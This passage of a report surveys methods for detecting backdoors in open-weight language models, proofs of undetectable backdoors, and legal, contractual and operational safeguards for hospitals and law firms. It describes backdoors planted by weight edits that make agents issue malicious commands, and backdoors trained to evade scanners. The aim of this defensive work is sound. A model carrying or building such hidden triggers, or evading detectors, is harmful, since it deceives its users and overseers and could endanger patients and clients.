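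Khilar's own method is designed to identify the trigger. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary, then compares this with the changes in a few clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is necessary because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect some tokens more than others. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method's top candidate was "ledger". It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

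The method never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It could therefore help a firm that knows a supplier started from Qwen but can't repeat the supplier's fine-tuning. It wouldn't help if the supplier hadn't disclosed the base model. All the models tested had under a billion weights.

The method also failed against attackers who anticipated it. Khilar built 16 models with the backdoor arranged to avoid the layers being scanned, and the method identified none of their triggers, though avoiding those layers destroyed the backdoor in four of the models. It also missed the triggers in all eight models that Khilar had trained to defeat its formula. Those backdoors worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't fall. In each of the eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer, so a longer list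 of candidates might have caught it, but would also have produced an unknown number of false alarms.

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and other Microsoft researchers scanned complete models without any original. They had planted backdoors that make an AI agent issue a malicious command. One edit altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer. A neuron here is one entry in the layer's key, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. The backdoor worked on at least 98.8% of test inputs that contained the trigger, and the command never appeared in tests without the trigger.

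One detector, trained on 151 models, looks for neurons in the last layer whose weights stand out from the others. In a test on 66 models, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 unedited ones (9.7%).

Two of the detector's five measurements came from AI systems that the researchers had asked to inspect the models. The researchers based the other three on how they had made the edits, which an investigator facing an unknown attacker wouldn't know. Without those three, the detector caught as many edited models but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 unedited ones. All the edited models came from just three base models, so the ones in the test were closely related to the ones used to train the detector. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on their own family of edits.

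They also had two AI systems audit all 114 edited and 103 unedited models directly, spending up to two hours on each model. GPT-6 Astra correctly flagged 83 edited models and wrongly flagged only one unedited model, but gave no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often. It correctly cleared 96 unedited models but also cleared 47 edited ones.

### Signs of a backdoor in the output

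Other scanners run the model and try to provoke the hidden behaviour. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested one that inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, in case one of them is a trigger. The scanner then searches the answers for signs of an attack, such as a request to run a program or download a file.

The scanner labelled four of five altered models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 unaltered models, so no model was labelled "clean". Tanveer had refined the rule using these models, so it may do worse on new ones. The altered model that the scanner failed to identify was connected with Ollama, the program that the Shanghai hospital uses, but Tanveer doesn't establish whether Ollama caused the miss.

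Most altered models received the scanner's stronger verdict and no unaltered ones did, so that verdict is the useful one. The weaker verdict, "suspicious", was slight evidence that a model was clean. The scanner would probably miss a backdoor that changes a drug dose, because the wrong dose would not look like an attack on a computer.

Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in early 2026. It is apparently the one that Khilar treats as the standard to beat, which detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. That scanner runs each model under 510 settings for choosing its words and looks for phrases that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention. Users don't need to know the trigger beforehand, but they have to run a model they don't trust.

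Models can memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor and may repeat them if prompted in the right way, which offers another clue. Tanveer tried this on one model that had learned a backdoor in training and recovered its hidden phrase in 31 of 39 attempts. The same test recovered nothing from a model with directly edited weights. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, but the difference makes sense because a direct edit needn't involve any examples for the model to memorise. A hospital worried about weight edits shouldn't rely on a scanner that works only this way.

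None of these tests included enough models to measure error rates precisely. *ToxScreen* included roughly 800 backdoored models, so much larger tests are possible. Truthfulness scores exposed some of those models, but a low score is a warning only if someone knows what the clean model would have scored.

### What a flag is worth

Most of the models flagged by a detector that catches 91% of altered models may be unaltered. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models and someone has altered 10 of them. At the rates that Zeng and colleagues found, the detector would flag about 9 of the altered models and 967 of the 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be altered.

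In general, if a share p of models are altered, the chance that a flagged model is one of them is

P(altered | flagged) = 0.914p / (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p))

| Share of models altered | Chance that a flagged model is altered | Chance that an unflagged model is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 9% |

Nobody knows which row describes the models that hospitals and law firms download. The detector's rates are also uncertain. It raised 3 false alarms among 31 unedited models, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. If 1 model in 100 is altered, that range puts the chance that a flagged model is altered between about 3% and 32%.

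When tampering is rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every altered model. GPT-6 Astra caught only 73% of the altered models, but it wrongly flagged only 1 of 103 unaltered ones. If 1 model in 100 were altered, about 43% of its flags would be correct, compared with 9% of the detector's. One false alarm is too few to measure the rate well, but GPT-6 Astra's advantage over the detector is probably real.

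A flag from the detector multiplies the odds of tampering by about nine. That is a good reason to investigate, but not to accuse whoever converted the file. For a hospital choosing between several similar downloads, the simplest response is to pick another one. It would reject about a tenth of untampered models, which matters little if there are plenty to choose from. Hugging Face couldn't reject every flagged model, because a 9.7% false-positive rate across 2.9 million repositories would mean about 280,000 false alarms.

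A flagged model is more likely to have been edited if there was already a reason for suspicion. If a pharmacist has reported a strange dose, or the file came from an account with a misspelt name, the right row of the table may be 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. If two independent tests with these same rates both flagged the model, the chance would rise from 1% to about 47%. Two scans of the same weights are unlikely to be independent, though, because a harmless oddity could trigger both. Asking the model about a list of important drug facts would be a better second test.

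A model that passes the scan is less likely to contain the kind of edit the detector was built to find. The result provides almost no evidence about planted drug facts, because the researchers didn't test any.

### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners will help, but there are some backdoors that no practical scanner can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple neural networks in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). If a customer pays a dishonest company to train a model, the company can return a backdoored model that the customer can't tell from an honestly trained one, even by examining every weight.

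More precisely, for any test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time,

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

The detection rate and the false-positive rate are then practically equal, so a flag leaves the odds of tampering where they were. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker constructs the model's weights, as a company training a model for a customer can.
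- The network has two layers and is of a special type that uses random features. The proof doesn't cover the transformers used in medical and legal assistants.
- Certain mathematical problems, which involve finding a faint pattern in what looks like random noise, are too hard for computers to solve efficiently. Many cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The investigator has only realistic computing power.

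Khilar describes later work that weakens some of these limits. Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to trained image models, including a kind of transformer. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors in certain deep networks that even an investigator with unlimited computing power could not detect. These papers also assume that the attacker constructs the weights.

A backdoor may be easier to detect if the attacker has to teach it through poisoned examples. Kaneko argues that training can teach a model only triggers that are reasonably easy to learn, and that an investigator with the weights could reconstruct those. Someone who edits the weights directly isn't limited to such triggers. But the known methods for editing language models are much cruder than the constructions in these proofs, and the detectors above find many of their edits.

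The theorem doesn't apply when the investigator has an authentic original to compare with. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, honest training is partly random and could produce many different models, so the customer doesn't know which weights to expect. A hospital with the developer's release does know, so it can detect a backdoor added later from the changed digest, even if no one can recognise the backdoor itself.

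The comparison has to be between files, though. In a second result, Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to construct a backdoor that can be added to any model. Someone who can only put questions to the original and the altered copy has no practical way to find an input on which they differ. A customer who can't get the supplier's weights therefore couldn't rule out such a backdoor by testing, even with a clean model's answers to compare against.

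Comparing a model's files with the original release can't expose a backdoor that the developer put in that release, and the comparison is less conclusive after fine-tuning. Tanveer compared two fine-tuned models with their shared original and scored how much the most-changed weights in each stood out, treating any score above 3 as suspicious. The backdoored model scored 14.6 and the harmless one 14.1.

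## What must a hospital or law firm be able to show before relying on the model?

No check can rule out a planted fault, so a hospital or law firm has to decide how far to rely on a model that might contain one. The law leaves much of that decision to them. None of the main US or EU rules for lawyers, medical software or AI expressly requires an organisation to compare its model's weights with the publisher's release, but it is hard to show compliance with several of them without doing so.

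### Lawyers' duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) explained how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but every US state has adopted some version of the underlying rules. A competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but not technical expertise, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Managing lawyers must set policies and train staff. For outside suppliers, the ABA repeats its earlier outsourcing advice, such as checking references and security policies. The opinion doesn't mention where a supplier got its model.

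Confidentiality gets more attention than accuracy. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter the client's information into a tool that learns from its users, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A firm that runs its own copy of a model largely avoids this problem, but the model could still give the wrong filing deadline.

A careful lawyer could follow the ABA's opinion and still miss an edit. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer using a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a test on 50 contracts has about a 90% chance of missing an edit that affects one contract in 500.

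The English High Court was stricter about research in its June 2025 ruling on Ayinde and Al-Haroun, two cases in which lawyers had relied on false citations. In Al-Haroun, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. A lawyer who skipped that check would probably get little sympathy if they later discovered that someone had tampered with the model.

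### US rules for medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but Congress excluded certain software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA (2026) explains how the agency applies the four conditions for this exclusion. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must give recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each one.

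FDA's examples of software excluded from device regulation include programs that identify drug interactions from current official labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A hospital's drug-interaction assistant could therefore be excluded, but it fits the example less well if the model answers partly from what it learned in training, because a pharmacist can't look that up. FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, including the data used. A hospital that downloaded its model can describe its own testing but often not the original training data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exclusion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

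Makers of regulated devices must show more. Since 2023, US law has required them to give FDA a list of software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities if their devices contain software and can connect to the internet. FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends that devices authenticate their software, for instance by checking a signature. The guidance is not binding, but this recommendation is the closest US medical rules come to a weight check, since a weights file could reasonably count as software.

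FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. Patients, clinicians and companies submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could still be years away, noting that FDA published its first paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later.

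RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into other companies' underlying models among the risks described in FDA's discussion paper. FDA proposes to focus on behaviour, with the device's maker testing the finished product. The proposed test subjects include drug interactions, contraindications and doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Testers would also repeat and reword questions, which would help detect edits that work on only some wordings.

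FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, favours this and has proposed rerunning tests every night to catch a supplier that changes its model without notice. Nightly tests should catch a broad change quickly, but they are much weaker against an edit that affects one question in 10,000. A fixed set of 500 questions has about a 95% chance of including none that the edit affects, and repeating the same questions each night doesn't help. With 500 new questions each night, the hospital would need about two months to reach a 95% chance of asking an affected one.

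### The end of the US "nutrition label"

Hospitals are also about to lose some information that US rules entitled them to. Under a 2024 rule called HTI-1, developers of certified patient-record systems had to provide facts about the decision-support tools they supplied. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these included each tool's developer, funding source, revision dates and intended use, and descriptions of its training and test data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

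A new rule, HTI-5, abolishes the requirement from 28 December 2026, along with duties to manage the risks of predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, presents the rule as a way to cut developers' costs. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that developers had told ONC most clinicians did not engage with the information. The rule also removes a specific reference to checking for drug interactions and allergies. Certified systems will still support such checks because ONC kept medications and allergies among the data that decision-support tools must handle.

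The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. But the label would not have exposed an edit to the weights. None of the items on HIMSS's list is a digest or a signature, so a developer could fill in every one accurately without knowing that someone had altered the model. The label was more useful for helping a hospital decide what to ask, for example about an unexplained revision date or a vague description of the training data.

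Hospitals can still ask, but now they must do it through their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence and service agreements. Some commenters warned ONC that developers might bring back the removed features as paid extras.

### European rules

A drug-interaction assistant that may not be regulated as a medical device in the United States probably is one in Europe. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Snitem case that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs certification by an independent body. Its maker must manage information-security risks and specify protections against unauthorised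 access. The regulation doesn't mention model weights, but an assessor could reasonably ask how the maker knows its model is authentic.

A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can avoid certification if it has a quality management system, keeps the device within the same legal entity, and shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It must also publish a declaration about the device and still meet the general safety requirements. A hospital that compressed a downloaded model itself would therefore have to justify the compression as a manufacturer would.

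The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a weight check. Where appropriate, high-risk systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "model poisoning", the Act's term for tampering with pre-trained components used in training. The term can reasonably be read to cover a downloaded base model, and signature checks would be an obvious measure, though the Act doesn't prescribe a method. The duty isn't yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

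The Act gives most of these duties to a system's provider, who develops it and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer, who uses the system at work, must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that builds an assistant for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

A customer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital would become a provider if it bought a general chatbot and turned it into a certified prescribing device. Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally takes on those duties only if the modification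 uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Compressing a model, or fine-tuning it on a few thousand questions, uses far less.

Most law firms won't have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when they use an AI research assistant. The Act's high-risk list covers systems that help courts research and apply the law, but not those that help a private lawyer advise a client.

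| Rule | Who has to follow it | Closest it comes to a weight check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyers, through state rules | Understand the tool and verify its output | Advisory |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Makers of software for clinicians | Explain how the developer built and validated it | Current, not binding |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Makers of connected devices | Authenticate the device's software | Current, not binding |
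| HTI-1 information duties | Developers of certified record systems | Disclose revisions and describe training data | End on 28 December |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Manage information-security risks | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers | Guard against model poisoning, where appropriate | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### What licences and contracts promise

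Open-model licences give users very little protection. The Shanghai hospital uses Qwen3-14B, which is provided "as is" under the Apache 2.0 licence, without any warranty. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has similar terms. If a fault in either model led a hospital to harm a patient, the hospital would have little chance of recovering its losses from the developer.

Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes a modified file to mark it prominently as changed. A converter who secretly edited a Qwen model and published it would probably be in breach. The requirement gives honest converters a reason to describe their changes, but it won't deter someone who intends to cause harm. It also doesn't apply to a modified model that a supplier runs only on its own servers. The MIT licence doesn't require anyone to mark changes.

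A supplier's contract can promise more, because the customer is paying. Standard software terms often disclaim accuracy and limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. The written promises about the model may therefore be more useful to a law firm than the right to sue.

The most useful promises are ones that somebody could check. A supplier can't honestly guarantee that its model has no backdoors, because nobody can prove that. It can state that on a certain date it verified the signature on a named release, then made only the listed changes. If that turns out to be false, the customer can show it. Zeng and colleagues advise customers to ask for the declared base model, the modifications and any evidence from audits, and Innolitics recommends negotiating fixed model versions and notice of changes. A hospital or law firm could ask the supplier for:

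- the exact base model and revision, in confidence if necessary, and the record of its signature or digest check
- a list of later changes to the weights and who made them
- notice of any new version, with time to test it before the old one disappears
- an agreement to keep the weights it received and the weights it put into use
- permission for an independent auditor to compare the two
- prompt notice of any suspected tampering, and help finding the affected answers

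European device makers will have some legal support when they ask for this. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Developers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### A hospital's drug-interaction assistant

An assurance case sets out why a system is fit for a stated use, with the evidence for each claim and the doubts that remain. To write one, the organisation must connect its evidence to a decision.

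Suppose a hospital downloads a signed model, checks the signature and then compresses the model to 4 bits itself. Pharmacists use the compressed model to look for drug interactions, and it retrieves passages from official drug labels. The hospital already has a conventional interaction checker, which compares prescriptions with a commercial database.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What the doubt permits |
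|---|---|---|---|
| The download is the publisher's release | The signature is valid, and staff confirmed the key separately | The publisher may have signed a faulty model, or a thief may have had the key | Use as a starting point, not as proof of good advice |
| The compressed file comes only from that release | Two employees ran the same conversion separately and got identical weights | Compression may have introduced or exposed a fault | Testing the compressed version for clinical use |
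| The assistant runs the approved file | Software checks every file's digest at each start | An administrator could alter both the files and the record | Routine use, if different people control the two |
| It answers correctly about the most dangerous combinations | Staff compared its answers with the database, with retrieval on and off | A fault may depend on a trigger or on a combination that nobody tested | Advice to pharmacists, but not automatic approval |
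| The existing checker will catch a missed interaction | The checker runs on every prescription, and the assistant can't change its alerts | The database may be incomplete, and pharmacists may dismiss a correct alert | Extra warnings and explanations |

The hospital has strong evidence for the first three claims because it controls the whole route from the signed release to the running model. This control rules out most of the places where an outsider could have altered the copy. The evidence about clinical answers is weaker, so the permitted use depends mainly on the last two claims.

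The hospital can reasonably let the assistant add warnings and explain them in non-urgent cases. It shouldn't let the assistant cancel an alert from the conventional checker or release a prescription. With that restriction, an edit that hides a drug interaction can't remove a warning the pharmacist would otherwise have seen.

The assistant can still make the pharmacist less careful about prescriptions it doesn't flag, as Liu and colleagues feared in Shanghai. Its screen therefore shouldn't display a green tick or "no problems found". The screen could list any warnings and otherwise stay unchanged.

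A hospital that has to keep running its conventional checker can still benefit from the assistant, which can read things the checker can't, such as a doctor's note that the patient takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that interacts with many drugs. If the remedy appears only in that note, the checker offers no protection, and an edit to the model could make the assistant ignore the remedy. The hospital is still no worse off than without the assistant, as long as pharmacists keep reading the notes whenever they would read them now. If the hospital plans to save money by having them stop, it needs much better evidence about the model.

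### A law firm's research assistant

A law firm may buy a research assistant from a supplier that has fine-tuned an open-weight model, won't name that model, and runs the product on its own servers. The firm then has no files to check, and it can't use public information about the base model's tests or known faults because it doesn't know which model was used.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What the doubt permits |
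|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier started from an authentic release | A written assurance, or an auditor's report that keeps the name confidential | Without the report, the firm has only the supplier's word | Finding leads, but no unchecked advice |
| The supplier made only the changes it disclosed | Its training records and a comparison of weights by an auditor | Legitimate fine-tuning can hide an edit, and training data can contain falsehoods | The same, even with a good audit |
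| The firm is using the version it tested | A fixed version in the contract, and notice of changes | A small unannounced change could go unnoticed | Regular use, with the tests repeated after each update |
| It states the main rules correctly | Lawyers tested every limitation period the firm relies on, with dates | The tests can't cover every precedent or drafting preference | First drafts of research notes |
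| A lawyer will catch a wrong answer before the client relies on it | The lawyer opens each source and records the check | The lawyer may never learn about a case the assistant omitted | Advice that the lawyer can support from the sources |

This case has much weaker evidence of the model's origin, but it can still support useful work. The lawyer can check a statute or judgment directly without trusting the model, which is harder for a pharmacist with a queue of prescriptions. The firm can let staff use the assistant to find sources, summarise them and prepare drafts. The diary system should calculate deadlines separately, and clauses in drafts should come from the firm's approved collection.

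Before telling a client that they have no claim, a lawyer should search an ordinary legal database without using the assistant, because the client will probably give up and nobody will check the advice again. The lawyer should do the same when a client is about to accept a settlement because the law appears to be against them.

The supplier may have legitimate reasons for refusing to name the base model, such as avoiding publicity about a Chinese model or keeping its methods from competitors. A confidential disclosure to an auditor would address either concern. If the supplier refuses that too, the firm should record the model's origin as unknown and not expand the permitted use just because the tests went well.

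### Checks that don't depend on the model

An independent check works only if an edit to the model can't affect it. A hospital can use a drug database that runs on its own software, but asking the same model a second time isn't an independent check. Asking a different assistant may not be either, if both suppliers started from the same altered copy. A law firm can use a citation checker to confirm that a case exists and that later courts haven't overruled it, but the checker can't confirm that the assistant described the case correctly.

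The check should also use facts that haven't passed through the assistant. If the assistant sends the database a list of drugs extracted from a patient's notes and leaves one out, the database can miss an interaction. A diary system will calculate the wrong deadline if the assistant enters the wrong start date or classifies an ordinary contract as a deed. The prescription system should send the database its own list of drugs, and a lawyer should enter the date and type of claim in the diary system.

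Limiting a model's permissions protects against edits that make it take harmful actions. Zeng and colleagues note that the damage from a backdoored agent depends on what it is permitted to do, and that a very short hidden command can be enough to take over an account. They recommend denying the model access to passwords, sensitive files and live systems unless it needs them, and requiring approval before it changes files or sends data outside. A legal research assistant doesn't need to send emails or file court documents. A drug-interaction assistant needs to read the current patient's prescriptions but not change them, and it probably doesn't need other patients' records.

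### The weakness of expert review

Nearly every rule and contract depends on a professional to check the output, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias), which makes that check less effective. An edit to the model's weights could cause either of the two errors the FDA distinguishes, which are following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

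Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists followed many of these. They classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

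Pharmacists might resist a wrong number better than the radiologists did, because a maximum dose is less ambiguous than a mammogram can be. But the radiologists saw wrong suggestions fairly often, whereas someone who has received thousands of good answers from an edited model has more reason to trust the next one.

People may check less carefully when they know another check exists, which can undo much of the benefit of having several. Suppose an edit affects 36 answers a year and the drug database catches 90% of them, which leaves about four. If pharmacists catch half of those, about two get through. If they relax because they know about the database and catch only one in ten, more than three get through. Multiplying failure rates measured separately for the database and the pharmacists would therefore underestimate how many errors get through.

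Hospitals and law firms can measure how often their reviewers catch errors by mixing known wrong answers into the review queue, with a safeguard that keeps those answers from reaching a patient or client. If reviewers catch 24 of 40, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. The wrong answers should include omissions, since a reviewer who reliably spots a doubled dose may still not notice that a warning is missing.

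For high-stakes questions, reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the model's. This gives up much of the time the model saves, so it is realistic only for a short list of questions, such as whether the deadline for a claim has passed. For other work, the assistant can show the source before its conclusion, so that reviewers at least have a chance to form their own view of it first.

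### Finding past advice and replacing the model

When somebody discovers a planted fault, the organisation has to find everyone the fault may have affected. Its logs should contain each question, the retrieved passages, the answer, the time, the user and the exact model version, so that it can search for every answer about the drug or limitation period involved. It should also record what the professional did with each answer, because a pharmacist, for example, may have ignored a wrong one.

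Good logs can also help find the fault. If the organisation has a clean baseline, it can put the logged questions to both the baseline and the model in use, then compare the answers. At 1,000 questions a day, a year's log contains 365,000 questions, which would take each model about four days at one per second. Unlike an invented test, the log contains the phrases, dates and document types from real work, so it will include a backdoor's trigger if anyone has already set it off. The models would often disagree by chance, so staff would start with answers about the drugs or deadlines that caused concern.

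The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many legal errors, which may go unnoticed for years. Keeping logs longer is also risky, because they contain patient records or privileged advice. They need at least as much protection as the files they came from, and few people should have access to them.

The organisation also needs a way to stop using the model without stopping work. The simplest replacement is the procedure staff followed before the assistant. It will fail if nobody remembers it, so a hospital could switch the assistant off for an afternoon once or twice a year and see whether pharmacists can still manage the queue. A law firm could check that its lawyers still have accounts for an ordinary research database.

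If the work can't continue without an assistant, the organisation should have a second one that has passed the same tests. If someone altered the model after download, a fresh copy of the original release is enough. But a fault in the release itself may also affect other models built on it, so the second assistant should use a base model from a different developer. A law firm would have to ask its suppliers which base models they use to confirm this.

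### What a small clinic or firm can do

A clinic with two doctors can't convert models, examine weights and test thousands of drug pairs, and it shouldn't be expected to. The ABA already adjusts the amount of checking it expects to the tool and the task. Most small organisations should buy an assistant rather than run a downloaded model, and spend their limited time on the contract and on independent checks. A small clinic may already have a drug interaction database, and a lawyer can look up a statute in a few minutes.

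Much of the remaining work can be done once for many users. A regional hospital or purchasing group could verify a release, compress it, test it and give its members the result with a signed list of digests. A bar association could commission one confidential audit of a popular research assistant and publish the conclusion. FDA has proposed a similar arrangement for devices, in which a model's developer could voluntarily submit one confidential file for many device makers to cite. According to Innolitics, FDA would like the file to cover the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. The file could usefully include the release's digests too. FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information, so device makers may have to insist on it.

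Test questions also cost little to share. NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench is free to download, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the benchmark's risk categories are now part of a public index that compares models on harmful and legitimate requests. Clinics would still need questions about doses and drug interactions, some of them kept private. Pharmacists' organisations are better placed to write these.

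If a group shares a model, one altered copy could reach every member, so the members should check the digests themselves and ask who else has reviewed the group's work.

A small clinic or law firm has little bargaining power with a large supplier, but it can join others in asking the same questions, and the supplier can reuse answers it has already given to a large hospital. If the supplier doesn't answer, the clinic or firm can still limit what it uses the assistant for. Drafting an appointment letter or summarising a document that a lawyer will read anyway needs far less assurance than choosing a dose or telling a client that a legal deadline has passed.
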